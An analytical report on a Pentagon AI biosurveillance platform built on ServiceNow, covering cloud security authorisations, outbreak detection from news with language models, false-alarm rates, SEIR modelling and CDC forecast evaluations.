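ServiceNow offers the US government two separate clouds. One, the Government Community Cloud, runs in ServiceNow's own data centres. FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services, lists it as certified at "Class D (High)", the level for unclassified data whose loss or exposure could cause severe harm. The cloud's entry in the FedRAMP marketplace shows 100 authorisations to use it. The Pentagon has also approved this cloud at Impact Level 4, which covers controlled unclassified information, such as many medical records.

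The National Security Cloud is for the Pentagon, its partners and related federal agencies, and runs on Microsoft's Azure Government. ServiceNow (2022) announced that the Pentagon had provisionally authorised the cloud at Impact Level 5, with 430 security controls. Level 5 covers more sensitive unclassified data, including data in unclassified national security systems. ServiceNow said its AI agents and Workflow Data Fabric would be available in this cloud from June 2025, so Cyberhill could probably use both.

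Secret data requires Impact Level 6. Google Cloud has that authorisation, and Salesforce, a direct competitor of ServiceNow, offers a version of its platform that can hold Top Secret data. ServiceNow's public sector page lists Levels 4 and 5 but nothing higher. DIU preferred companies with experience developing Top Secret software, so it may have wanted a system that ServiceNow's government clouds can't host.

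One way around this is for Cyberhill to keep the platform unclassified and let analysts combine its results with secret intelligence elsewhere. Another is for the Pentagon to run its own copy of ServiceNow on a classified network, since ServiceNow lets customers host the software themselves. That copy could take in news stories from unclassified networks, but officials would have to review any secret material before sending it the other way. Analysts might end up with two versions of the "unified picture", one less complete than the other.

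The cloud's authorisation also doesn't automatically cover what Cyberhill builds on it. If Cyberhill's code shows a patient's record to the wrong person, Microsoft's secure data centre won't prevent the leak. Pentagon officials still have to approve the application and its connections to other systems. Software that ServiceNow acquires may need separate approval too. Moveworks, an AI company that ServiceNow agreed to buy in 2025, had only a FedRAMP Moderate authorisation when ServiceNow (2026) described plans to seek High and Level 5. The same could be true of data.world's technology.

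### Commercial or purpose-built software

Building on ServiceNow should be faster than building a system designed entirely for biosurveillance, because Cyberhill doesn't have to write its own software for logins, permissions and passing records between people. The public timeline doesn't show much of an advantage so far, since Cyberhill was still developing the AI functions fifteen months after DIU announced the award, but it is unclear when Cyberhill started using ServiceNow.

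Security approval should also be easier, because officials have already reviewed ServiceNow's application software and the computers it runs on, and they can reuse much of that work. A purpose-built system could get part of the same benefit by running on Azure Government or another approved cloud, but officials would still have to review its application software.

Cost depends heavily on how many people need a licence. As an invented example, suppose ServiceNow charged $1,200 a year for each user, and maintaining similar software would take ten engineers at $250,000 each. Licences for 300 analysts would cost $360,000 a year, far less than the $2.5 million for engineers, but licences for 20,000 commanders and staff officers would cost $24 million. A large customer would negotiate a discount. Even so, before signing a production contract, the Pentagon should settle what it will pay for users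 who only read reports.

The Pentagon would also become dependent on ServiceNow. The Pentagon could export the data, but the screens, rules and workflows that Cyberhill builds with ServiceNow's tools wouldn't run on another company's platform. ServiceNow has competitors, which gives the Pentagon some bargaining power for now. Salesforce (2026), for example, announced in August that its AI agents had Level 5 authorisation. Storing the knowledge graph in a standard format and keeping the disease models outside ServiceNow would make a later move cheaper.

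A purpose-built system can also leave the Pentagon dependent on a contractor, especially if no one else understands the code. ServiceNow seems a good choice for tracking alerts because it already does similar work for other customers. There is less reason to use it for epidemiological modelling, for which researchers already have specialised tools.

Popular commercial software also attracts attackers. In July 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added two ServiceNow flaws to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited. The flaws could let an outsider run code on a customer's system without logging in. A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis reported that a user could work out what was in restricted records from the number that matched a search. In a biosurveillance system, someone could search for hepatitis in a particular unit and learn that one restricted record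 matched, which the privacy controls were supposed to conceal.

ServiceNow released fixes for all these flaws. In 2024 it updated the systems it hosted, but customers who ran their own copies had to install the fix themselves. A copy on a classified Pentagon network would be harder for outsiders to reach, but the Pentagon would have to keep it up to date. Purpose-built software has flaws too, and often fewer people are looking for them.

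## Finding possible outbreaks in open-source reports

Two of the platform's four AI functions deal with open-source signals: translation and enrichment, and disease classification. Cyberhill Partners has not published its methods for either, but other organisations have described how they do similar work. Their results suggest where Cyberhill's software is likely to do well and where it will need help.

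Suppose a local newspaper published the invented Indonesian story online on Thursday, November 12, 2026. According to the story, nineteen workers at a poultry farm in the village of Sukamaju have had fever and a cough since Monday. The farm has also lost 1,200 chickens, and the district health office has taken samples.

### Collecting the story

The software first has to find reports of possible outbreaks. It can follow a short list of trusted outlets or search thousands of sources. The World Health Organization (WHO) hosts a system that does the latter, called Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS). It gathers articles in many languages from over 13,000 sources, according to *The World Health Organization's public health intelligence activities during the COVID-19 pandemic*. More than 110 countries use it, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system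 to boost global health security*.

Screening more sources finds slightly more signals but takes far more reading. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) compared a short and a long source list at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency. For two weeks in July 2023, the officer on duty screened 56 EIOS sources as usual while an evaluator screened more than 1,000. The institute reported 20 signals in that time. The short list contained 15 of them among 1,138 articles, while the long list contained 16 among 35,546 articles and typically had them about half a day earlier.

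With only 20 signals, the difference between 15 and 16 could easily be due to chance. The institute also counted only signals that its own team had reported, so an outbreak that everyone missed would not lower either score. Four of the 20 came from restricted official channels, such as the European Union's early warning system, and reading the news could not have replaced those channels. The test also predates version 2.0 of EIOS, which launched with AI features and new sources (EIOS, 2025).

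The worst error in collection is a gap that nobody notices. When the German team checked its 56 sources in December 2023, only 35 were active. Another 16 were supplying no articles, although EIOS had not marked them as inactive. An analyst would see no error message and no outbreaks, the same as for a healthy region. Cyberhill could catch this by having the platform warn analysts when a newspaper that normally publishes every day stops supplying articles.

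A monitoring service can also miss outbreaks reported in languages it doesn't search. EPIWATCH, an AI outbreak-monitoring service, added search terms in Nigerian Pidgin and then collected 112 outbreak reports from Nigeria in March 2024. The median for March in earlier years was 27, according to *Early Detection and Surveillance of Infectious Disease Outbreaks in Nigeria*. Some of the increase may reflect a rise in actual outbreaks. The baseline also looks wrong, because the same comparison gives a median of 29 for Lassa fever alone, and one disease can't have a higher median than all diseases together. Still, a service plausibly finds more Nigerian outbreaks once it searches in a language that many Nigerians use.

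Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu levels from Google searches instead of reports. It looked promising at first but later badly overestimated flu, and Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. According to *AI-driven epidemic intelligence*, a 2025 review, the model fitted past data too closely and didn't account for how news coverage changes what people search for. A platform that counted news stories could overestimate disease in the same way.

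### Translating it

The platform can translate the whole story into English and work from the translation, or it can ask a language model questions in English about the Indonesian text. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events Such as Disasters* (2025) describes a system that takes the second approach. The system gives a model the title and first three sentences of an article in English, Spanish or French, and asks in English about a particular event. The paper reports that this worked well for Spanish and French. Models have an enormous amount of text to learn from in those languages, so the result may not carry over to Javanese.

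Working from the original removes one source of error. But an analyst who can't read Indonesian still needs a translation to check the answer, so the platform probably needs both the original and a translation.

Translation software can get numbers wrong. The Indonesian for nineteen is "sembilan belas", so if the software drops "belas", nineteen sick workers become nine. Indonesians also write 1,200 as 1.200, which software could turn into 1.2 dead chickens. An analyst would notice and fix 1.2 chickens, but nine sick workers looks plausible. A second translation system could help if the platform highlighted any number on which the two disagree.

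Disease names can also be mistranslated. "Demam berdarah", literally "bleeding fever", is the ordinary Indonesian term for dengue. A literal translation would make a common local disease sound like Ebola. This error is easiest to see in the totals, where Indonesia would appear to have a lot of haemorrhagic fever and unexpectedly little dengue.

A vendor can advertise coverage of many languages even if its software was trained on data from only a few. *SPEED++* (2024) describes a system trained on about 5,000 tweets in four languages that could extract outbreak information in 65. The Pentagon should ask Cyberhill for a separate score in each language it needs, since an average could hide one in which the software hardly works.

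### Extracting the disease, place, date and case count

The software then has to turn the story into a record of the disease, place, date and number of cases. Older systems relied heavily on keyword lists and hand-written rules. Newer ones usually give a language model the text and a list of things to find.

In *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (2025), Consoli, Coletti and colleagues used three language models to extract facts from Disease Outbreak News, a series of official WHO reports. They gave each model the same instructions, including one not to invent missing information, and used the majority answer. The researchers, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested the method on 171 reports that experts had already labelled.

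They scored each kind of fact separately with a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of the models' answers that are right, with recall, the share of the labelled facts that they find. A perfect score is 1. The three models together scored 0.96 for the country, 0.87 for the date, 0.85 for the disease and 0.66 for the number of cases. (The paper's own precision and recall figures imply 0.88 for the disease, so the scores are not exact to the second decimal.)

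The models extracted case counts with 79% precision and 59% recall. If 100 stories each gave a case count, the models would correctly extract about 59 of those counts. Counts are hard to extract partly because a story often contains several. An article might mention nineteen sick workers, four in hospital, one positive test and 212 cases in the province since January, which all measure different things.

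The instructions may also have contributed to the poor score. In the version printed in the paper, the model has to find the number of deaths but record it under "cases". This may be an error only in the paper, but if the software had it too, part of the problem would be easy to fix.

A model trained specially on disease reports did somewhat better than general models in a larger test. In *PandemIQ Llama* (2026), Yang, Talaei and colleagues further trained a small open model from Meta on about 509,000 documents in 31 languages, mostly medical research. They asked it 30 questions about each of 1,508 outbreak reports. It answered 86% correctly, compared with 79% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

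That comparison favours the specialised model, which had also been trained on this type of question, while GPT-4o had only received instructions. A fairer comparison is with the original Meta model, which scored 77% after the same training on such questions. GPT-4o's score rose from 65% to 79% when the researchers wrote better instructions. That 14-point gain is twice its remaining gap to the specialised model, and rewriting instructions costs much less than training a model.

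The specialised model had trouble with the same facts as Consoli's three models. It scored 93% on the disease but 73% on case numbers. It named the city correctly 83% of the time, but scored 56% on questions that required a standard code for the country, state or city. This could make it hard to locate an outbreak in a village like Sukamaju, which shares its name with many others.

All these models are old by late-2026 standards. Cyberhill could probably get better scores with a current one, though nobody outside the project knows which model it uses. The order of difficulty seems likely to hold even as scores improve, because even a better model can't determine which Sukamaju an article refers to if the journalist didn't specify.

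The software must also distinguish the date an outbreak began from the date it was reported. The story says the workers have been ill "since Monday", so the software has to use the publication date to work out that this means November 9. If it records the publication date itself, November 12, the outbreak will appear to have started three days later than it did. In an example from Consoli and colleagues, WHO published a report on Nipah virus in India on May 31, 2018, but the outbreak date in the text was May 19.

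Leaving a field empty is usually safer than guessing, because the analyst can see that something is missing. The platform should display the original sentence beside each extracted number. It can also flag suspicious changes, such as a running total that falls from nineteen to four.

### Merging duplicates

By Friday, five other websites have copied the story, and one has rounded the number to "about twenty". If the platform treats the six articles as six outbreaks, it will show about 115 sick workers instead of nineteen. If it merges reports too readily, it will record a real outbreak at a second farm as part of the first.

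Comparing every pair among 10,000 articles would take about 50 million comparisons. A sensible method is to pick out likely pairs with a filter that needs little computing, such as matching disease and district names, and then have a language model compare only those pairs. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events Such as Disasters* describes a roughly similar system, which filters articles by keyword before questioning the model.

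The software also has to match different names for the same disease. Consoli and colleagues scored how similar names were in meaning, from 0 to 1, and treated pairs scoring above 0.8 as the same disease. This can match "dengue" with "breakbone fever". Their ten most common diseases still list avian influenza, with 570 events, separately from H5N1, a type of avian influenza, with 51. The method may have missed the connection or kept the distinction on purpose. Someone who searched only for the broader name could miss the 51 H5N1 events.

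Other projects also need this cleanup. *Constructing event graph and mining critical paths of Ebola virus disease* describes using the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to extract events from WHO reports, with a separate step to standardise names.

Analysts can spot both kinds of mistake if they know what to look for. Unmerged copies tend to have identical numbers and nearly identical wording. A record that combines two outbreaks may jump between villages, or its case count may rise and fall for no medical reason.

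### Classifying the report

The software should check whether a story describes an outbreak before it identifies the disease, because an article about a bird flu vaccine trial contains many of the same words as an article about a bird flu outbreak.

Yang and colleagues tested this with 4,500 news snippets in eight categories, such as outbreak reports, public health measures and research. Their specialised model averaged an F1 score of about 0.80, while DeepSeek's reasoning model, with carefully written instructions but no special training, scored 0.71. RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019, scored 0.76 after training on the task. A small, cheap model may be good enough for sorting thousands of articles a day.

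A disease is harder to identify when the source doesn't name it. The Sukamaju story mentions fever, a cough and dead chickens. Software could reasonably infer avian influenza, but the platform should store that guess separately from what the newspaper reported. Otherwise the next analyst may think a doctor made the diagnosis.

Deiner, Deiner and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics*, tested how well models infer such details from social media. They gave seven language models posts about conjunctivitis (pink eye), an eye infection or irritation. A program had generated 1,152 of the posts with known answers, and about 1,600 were real posts from Twitter/X, forums and YouTube. Eye specialists checked GPT-4's judgements of the cause. GPT-4 correctly ruled out a given cause in 83% to 100% of the posts that did not have it, but recognised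 only 32% to 71% of the posts that did. A system with this pattern will list many outbreaks as "cause unknown".

Some questions have no firm right answer to check the software against. GPT-4 agreed with the experts about severity more closely (0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the experts agreed with one another (0.38). A low score on such a question may partly reflect disagreement among the people who marked it.

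The most dangerous mistake is to assign a new disease to a familiar category. In early January 2020, WHO described what became COVID-19 as "pneumonia of unknown cause". Software that had to choose from a fixed list might have labeled it influenza, and the cases would have looked like ordinary winter flu. The platform therefore needs an "unknown" category, which analysts should check every day for signs such as a rise in reports of respiratory illness that fits no known disease.

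### Deciding whether to pursue it

An analyst now sees one record for the farm, with six articles attached. The German institute's procedure is a good model for the analyst's next steps. Its officers select a report if it meets any of five criteria: a serious effect on public health, an unusual or unexpected event, a risk of international spread, a risk of travel or trade restrictions, or high media interest in Germany. They check the report against official sources and present it at a daily meeting, where staff decide whether to include it in the institute's own reports.

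The Sukamaju story counts as unusual because people and poultry are ill at the same farm. The analyst decides to pursue it and asks for the district's sample results. Someone will spend an hour looking into the farm, but no commander has been warned yet.

People also make errors when looking for possible outbreaks in these reports. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of signals sometimes depended on who was on duty. The Pentagon could measure how much analysts differ by giving two of them the same day's reports and comparing their choices.

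The German evaluation also contains some of the best evidence for Cyberhill's approach. Six officers rated how much EIOS helped them with different tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. The median was 4 for detecting signals, but 2 for documenting them and 1.5 for reporting them. The researchers recommended connecting EIOS to software that manages events from start to finish. ServiceNow's software is designed for this, so Cyberhill may add more by tracking alerts well than by finding more of them.

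BEACON, a public service at Boston University, already combines AI and analysts in much the way Cyberhill proposes. A language model translates and prioritises articles collected by HealthMap, an outbreak-monitoring system at Boston Children's Hospital, according to the university's *BU Launches an Open-Source Infectious Diseases Monitoring Tool*. The model, which Yang and colleagues trained, also writes first drafts that analysts edit.

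BEACON (2026) published 2,169 reports in its first year, or about six a day. 孫 (2025), an official from Taiwan's disease control agency who visited in September 2025, wrote in *赴美國波士頓大學 BEACON監測計畫研習* that BEACON receives hundreds of items a day and that experts confirm each one before publication. Nearly half of BEACON's published reports start with a tip from an analyst, a partner or a member of the public rather than with automatic collection. If Cyberhill's platform has no easy way for a military doctor in Djibouti to send in a rumour, it may miss a large part of the available information.

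### Why most alerts are false

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well software separates important reports from the rest. Sensitivity is the share of real outbreaks that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless reports that it leaves unflagged. Both can be very high even when nearly all the alerts are false, because harmless reports far outnumber reports of real outbreaks.

Suppose the platform receives 10,000 reports a day, and two of them describe real outbreaks. With 95% sensitivity, it would flag an average of 1.9 of those two. With 99% specificity, it would also flag about 100 of the other 9,998. About 2% of its alerts would therefore point to a real outbreak.

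The numbers are invented, but the rarity of relevant signals is realistic. In the German test, the long list of sources contained 16 relevant signals in 35,546 articles, or about 4.5 per 10,000.

Cyberhill can improve on this by raising the specificity of the first check or by adding a second check of only the reports the first one flagged. The last row of the table assumes that the second check has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and that its mistakes are independent of the first check's.

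| Method | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check with 99% specificity | 1.9 | 100 | 2% | 95% |
| One check with 99.9% specificity | 1.9 | 10 | 16% | 95% |
| The 99% check followed by a second check | 1.7 | 5 | 25% | 85.5% |

The second check removes 95 false alerts a day, but it also discards a tenth of the real ones that reach it. Overall sensitivity is 95% of 90%, or 85.5%. The platform would miss about two important reports a week, compared with about one every ten days under a single check. A missed report doesn't always mean a missed outbreak, since a growing outbreak usually produces more reports. But the platform is meant to give early warning, and waiting for later reports delays it.

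Whether the second check is worthwhile depends on staffing. At three minutes each, 102 alerts take about five hours to read, which one analyst can manage in a shift. If the Pentagon can spare that analyst, it may do better to skip the second check and have a person read every alert. Without enough staff, people will start to skim and will miss more outbreaks even without the second check.

Older systems produced many false alerts. *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems* (Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues, 2013) compared signals of H5N1 influenza from March 2010 across several outbreak-monitoring services, including HealthMap and ProMED, a network whose expert moderators review outbreak reports. Depending on the system, 3% to 24% of signals were real. Individual systems had sensitivities of 38% to 72%, and their combined sensitivity was 93%. The systems evidently missed different events,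 which is a good reason to combine sources that work differently.

Comparable figures for the newer commercial services are harder to find. BlueDot, a Canadian company, uses AI in 65 languages along with human moderators, according to *Artificial intelligence in early warning systems for infectious disease surveillance*. It is famous for noticing COVID-19 before public health agencies warned of it. That was a success, but a buyer would also need to know how many other alerts BlueDot sent that year and how many were false alarms.

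### When two checks are really one

The 25% in the table is correct only if the two checks' errors are independent, and often they won't be. If the newspaper misheard the health office and five websites copied the newspaper, the platform can find six articles that agree and are all wrong. Two language models can also agree on a wrong answer if they are given the same faulty translation.

Suppose that half of the 100 false alerts come from errors in the source or translation, and that the second check always repeats those errors. Those fifty false alerts all pass. The second check stops 95% of the other fifty, so two or three of those also get through. Only about 3% of the remaining alerts are then real, instead of 25%, and the platform still misses the extra outbreaks.

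The voting method in the European study has a mild form of this problem. Two of its three models are versions of Mistral, so they may make the same mistakes and outvote the third. Voting raised the score for case counts only slightly, from 0.652 for the largest model alone to 0.658 for all three together.

A useful second check brings in new information. For the Sukamaju farm, that could be the district's laboratory result, a call to a local vet or a rise in visits to nearby clinics. The traceability that Cyberhill has promised could also help by showing analysts where each article got its facts, so that they count six copies as one source.

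### BioWatch's false alarms

The US government has had many false alarms from BioWatch, a Department of Homeland Security programme that began in 2003 and tests air samples from more than 30 cities for dangerous biological agents. It produced 149 mistaken detections from 2003 through 2014, according to a GAO figure reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can't be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). The programme cost nearly $87 million in fiscal year 2015, according to GAO's *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements* (2015).

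False alarms were rare on any given day. If 30 cities had run BioWatch every day for those 12 years, 149 alarms would be about one for every 900 days of operation in a city. That is a specificity of roughly 99.9%, the same as in the second row of the table. All 149 alarms were still false, because there were no real attacks for BioWatch to detect.

Most of the alarms came from harmless relatives of the bacterium that causes tularemia, or rabbit fever. Homeland Security officials argued that these were not false positives, because the system had correctly detected bacteria in the air. Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention called them false positives. Cyberhill's platform could provoke the same argument. An analyst could lose an hour to nineteen correctly reported cases of ordinary flu.

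Health officials sometimes also spent hours in tense discussion before deciding to disregard an alarm. Most alarms are false, so after enough of these discussions people may come to expect that the next one will be too.

In December 2012, BioWatch began using more specific tests to confirm positive results for this group of bacteria, and it had no further alarms through 2014. The new tests may be why, but GAO noted that the number of alarms had varied widely in earlier years for unexplained reasons, and it did not analyse how much of the fall was due to the changes.

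A system that raises few alarms isn't necessarily a good one, either. GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security had never set performance requirements for BioWatch, so officials couldn't interpret their test results. Cyberhill and the Pentagon can avoid this problem by agreeing on performance targets before they test the platform. They will also need to repeat the tests whenever Cyberhill changes the AI model or adds a language, because either change can alter sensitivity and specificity.

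## Estimating how an outbreak will spread and what would slow it

Once analysts believe an outbreak is real, a commander will want to know how many people will fall ill and what would slow the spread. Cyberhill's third AI function, epidemiological modelling, should help answer both questions. The company hasn't said which models it will use, but they probably include some version of SEIR, the standard model for a disease that passes from person to person and leaves people immune.

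### How the standard model works

SEIR stands for susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered. People who catch the disease move from susceptible to exposed, which here means infected but not yet able to infect others. They then become infectious, and finally they recover. Four equations give the daily change in each group:

| Equation | What it means |
|---|---|
| dS/dt = −βSI/N | Susceptible people catch the disease from infectious people |
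| dE/dt = βSI/N − σE | New infections join the exposed group, and others leave it as they become infectious |
| dI/dt = σE − γI | Exposed people become infectious, and infectious people recover |
| dR/dt = γI | Recovered people accumulate |

The symbols are:

- S, E, I and R are the numbers of people in the four groups, N is their total, and t is time in days.
- β (beta) is the number of people an infectious person would infect each day if everyone else were susceptible.
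- σ (sigma) is 1 divided by the latent period, the average time between catching the disease and becoming infectious.
- γ (gamma) is 1 divided by the infectious period, the average time a person can infect others.

Dividing β by γ gives the reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. An outbreak dies out if R₀ is below 1, but if R₀ is above 1, it can grow until so many people are immune that each infectious person infects fewer than one other on average.

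According to *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (Jafari, Fox and colleagues, 2026), researchers value these models because they are easy to interpret, but the models often struggle when conditions change quickly.

### An outbreak on a base of 5,000 people

Suppose a respiratory disease reaches a base of 5,000 people, none of them immune. The reproduction number is 2, the latent period is 2 days and the infectious period is 4 days, so β is 0.5, σ is 0.5 and γ is 0.25. If ten people are infectious, they infect about five others in a day, while two or three of the ten recover.

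While nearly everyone is susceptible, infections grow at a daily rate r that satisfies (r + σ)(r + γ) = βσ. Here r is about 0.14, so with compounding, infections grow about 15% a day and double in about five days.

A different equation gives z, the share of the base that eventually catches the disease: z = 1 − e^(−R₀z). The term e^(−R₀z) is the share that escapes infection. With a reproduction number (R₀) of 2, z is about 80%, or nearly 4,000 people, and about 770 people are infected at once at the peak.

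If the base cuts transmission by 30%, the reproduction number falls to 1.4 and the share infected falls to about 51%. The peak falls much further, from about 770 people to 230. A commander who looked only at the total would underestimate the benefit, because a unit can usually cope better with a few absences over several months than with hundreds in the same week.

All these results depend heavily on the reproduction number, which nobody will know precisely at first. The next table keeps the latent and infectious periods the same and starts with ten infected people.

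| Reproduction number | Doubling time | Infected after two weeks | Most infected at once | Eventually infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9 days | About 30 | About 320 | 58% |
| 2 | 5 days | About 70 | About 770 | 80% |
| 3 | 3 days | About 300 | About 1,500 | 94% |

A forecast that plots a single line, for a reproduction number of 2, would show about 70 infected people in two weeks but would not show the commander that 300 was also plausible.

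### What nobody knows in the first days

Analysts can estimate the growth rate from case counts, but the counts can also rise because a clinic starts testing more people. The reproduction number depends on the latent and infectious periods as well as the growth rate, with R₀ = (1 + r/σ)(1 + r/γ), where r is the growth rate, 1/σ is the latent period and 1/γ is the infectious period. If the latent period were 5 days and the infectious period 7, the same five-day doubling time would imply a reproduction number of about 3.4 instead of 2. The base would then have to block about 70% of transmission, rather than 50%, to stop the outbreak from growing.

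The number of people already infected is uncertain too, since some have mild symptoms and others are still in the latent period. Some people on the base may be immune because of an earlier, related disease. The model also assumes that everyone on the base is equally likely to meet everyone else, although a soldier has far more contact with people in the same barracks than with people in an office across the base.

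For the invented outbreak at the Indonesian poultry farm, the most important unknown is whether people can infect each other. If all nineteen workers caught the disease from chickens, the reproduction number among people could be well below 1. Fitting a curve to the workers' case counts can't distinguish this from the early stage of an epidemic. Investigators would need to check whether relatives who never visited the farm are getting sick.

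### Comparing countermeasures

An analyst can compare countermeasures by running the model with and without each one, then counting the infections avoided and the cost to the mission. In the next table, the cost is working days lost on the 5,000-person base. The assumptions are again invented:

- Half of infected people feel ill enough to miss five days of work.
- With isolation, medics find 60% of infected people early enough to prevent half of their transmission. This cuts total transmission by 30%. Each isolated person misses seven days.
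- With vaccination, medics vaccinate half the base before the disease arrives. The vaccine fully protects 60% of those people and does nothing for the rest. Each appointment costs half a day.

| Option | Infections | Infections avoided | Most infected at once | Working days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3,980 | 0 | 770 | 10,000 |
| Isolate infected people | 2,560 | 1,430 | 230 | 10,700 |
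| Vaccinate half the base | 1,790 | 2,200 | 160 | 5,700 |

Vaccination and isolation both lower the reproduction number to 1.4, but vaccination prevents about 770 more infections because it makes 1,500 people immune, while isolation leaves everyone susceptible.

The base loses slightly more working days with isolation than with no action, because some people with no symptoms have to stay away from work. If five days of isolation were enough, the base would lose about 7,700 working days instead. Even with seven days, a commander might reasonably choose isolation to avoid the high peak and reduce the number of severe cases. A fuller comparison would also count healthy people whom medics isolate by mistake.

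The vaccination figures are optimistic for an outbreak already under way. Vaccines often take about two weeks to give good protection, and infections on this base grow roughly sevenfold in that time. A new disease may also have no vaccine.

Postponing movement mainly protects people elsewhere. Suppose 50 people are about to fly to another base when 10 of the 5,000 people at their own base are infected. If the travellers are a random sample, the chance that at least one is infected is 1 − (1 − 10/5,000)^50, or about 10%. Two weeks later, with about 70 people infected, the chance is about 50%. A short delay therefore makes the trip riskier for the other base, unless the travellers spend the delay in quarantine.

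Waiting until the outbreak ends avoids the problem but could take about three months. In this model, one infected arrival has an even chance of starting a large outbreak at the second base. Leaving immediately therefore carries about a 5% risk of nearly 4,000 further infections, or about 200 on average. That risk may justify postponing a training course but not leaving another base without aircrew. Quarantining all 50 travellers for a week would remove much of the risk, especially with a test at the end, but would use up 350 working days.

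Public health agencies make similar comparisons using several models at once. Loo (2025) describes a project in which nine teams projected US COVID-19 hospitalisations and deaths over a year, under six combinations of vaccine policy and the virus's ability to evade immunity. The teams could estimate how many of these hospitalisations and deaths each policy would prevent. This approach suits the Pentagon because it shows whether a countermeasure still appears worthwhile when the assumptions change.

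### How forecasters keep score

The best evidence on short-term forecasting comes from contests run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In FluSight, the influenza contest, research teams forecast weekly hospital admissions for each state and the whole country up to four weeks ahead. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub works in much the same way. CDC combines the teams' forecasts into one, called an ensemble.

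Each forecast gives a range of possible counts. In the 2022–23 and 2023–24 flu seasons, teams gave 23 numbers for every place and week, according to *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025). One is the median, which the team thinks the true count is equally likely to be above or below. The other 22 are the ends of 11 intervals around the median. A 95% interval should contain the true count 95% of the time.

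The contests use the weighted interval score (WIS), for which lower is better. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) describes how it combines the error of the median with a score for each interval. For an interval from l to u, and a true count y, the interval score is:

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance from y to the interval, or 0 if y is inside)

Here α is the probability the forecaster leaves outside the interval, such as 0.05 for a 95% interval. With K intervals and a median m, the full score is:

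WIS = [½|y − m| + the sum of (α/2) × IS over all K intervals] / (K + ½)

Suppose two teams both forecast a median of 100 admissions and give only a 50% interval, which is 80 to 130 for the cautious team and 95 to 105 for the confident team. Lower scores are better. If 110 people are admitted, the confident team scores 8.3 and the cautious team 11.7. If 150 are admitted, the confident team scores 48.3 and the cautious team 38.3. The rule therefore favors narrow intervals only when the forecaster has good reason to be confident.

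Raw scores are larger when more people are in hospital, so CDC also compares each model with a baseline that repeats the previous week's number. A relative WIS of 0.7 means a score 30% lower than the baseline's.

### How well the forecasts do

Many models fail to beat even that baseline. Only 6 of 23 flu models did so in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 in 2022–23 (Mathis, 2023). In 2025–26, 12 of 39 beat it in every jurisdiction (CDC, *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation*, 2026). Beating it in every jurisdiction is a stricter test, so the lower share doesn't show that forecasts got worse.

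CDC's ensemble is more dependable. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, give national scores for three flu seasons:

| Season | Ensemble's WIS | Baseline's WIS | Share of true counts inside the ensemble's 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 2,590 | 3,716 | 81% |
| 2023–24 | 1,804 | 2,454 | 91% |
| 2024–25 | 2,828 | 5,025 | 92% |

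The ensemble scored 26% to 44% better than the baseline, but its intervals were too narrow, particularly in the first season.

Combining models helps because their errors partly cancel out and nobody knows in advance which will do best. The ensemble came seventh of 39 in 2025–26, but a health department couldn't have known at the start of the season which six models would beat it. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that the ensemble was among the top performers every year, while no single type of model was consistently best. Teams also tended to forecast more accurately the longer they had taken part, which is a reason for Cyberhill to work with experienced forecasters.

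CDC's ensemble takes the median of the submitted forecasts. Giving more weight to models that have recently done well has had mixed results. One weighted average scored 20% better than the plain median nationally in 2024–25, but another scored more than three times worse in 2022–23. Frutos and colleagues concluded that the plain median may be preferable until one weighting method proves consistently better.

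Ensembles still have trouble when an outbreak changes direction. In 2025–26, CDC's flu ensemble failed to predict both the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) reports a similar problem. Many models predicted that severe respiratory infections would start falling in late January, but the decline began in mid-February. A commander deciding when to lift restrictions would need to know when infections will start to fall.

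### Where AI has helped

The strongest AI result so far comes from Google. Its system has a language model write forecasting programs, tests them on past data, has the model revise the promising ones, and then combines the forecasts of several programs. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the combined forecasts matched or beat CDC's ensembles for flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) during the 2025–26 season. The team submitted its forecasts before the outcomes were known. In September 2026, *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (Shamsi, 2026) announced that the system had come first in CDC's flu evaluation.

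This approach could suit Cyberhill. The language model writes the program, but ordinary code produces the forecast, so an epidemiologist can inspect the method and rerun it. The system also worked for RSV despite having little past data. But RSV is a familiar disease with well-known seasons, and a new disease would be much harder to forecast.

Almost all of an earlier Google model's 11% improvement over CDC's COVID-19 ensemble came from an unfair advantage, according to *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026). *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) had reported the improvement on data from 2024–25. Hospitals often correct their counts after the first report. Google's model used the corrected numbers, while CDC's ensemble had only the numbers available at the time.

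The two models were equally accurate where hospitals barely revised the latest count. Google's model scored 31% lower (lower is better) only where hospitals later revised the count by more than a quarter, which happened in 18% of the combinations of state and week. Cyberhill should therefore save the data as they stood on each date, or tests of its forecasts on past outbreaks will overstate their accuracy.

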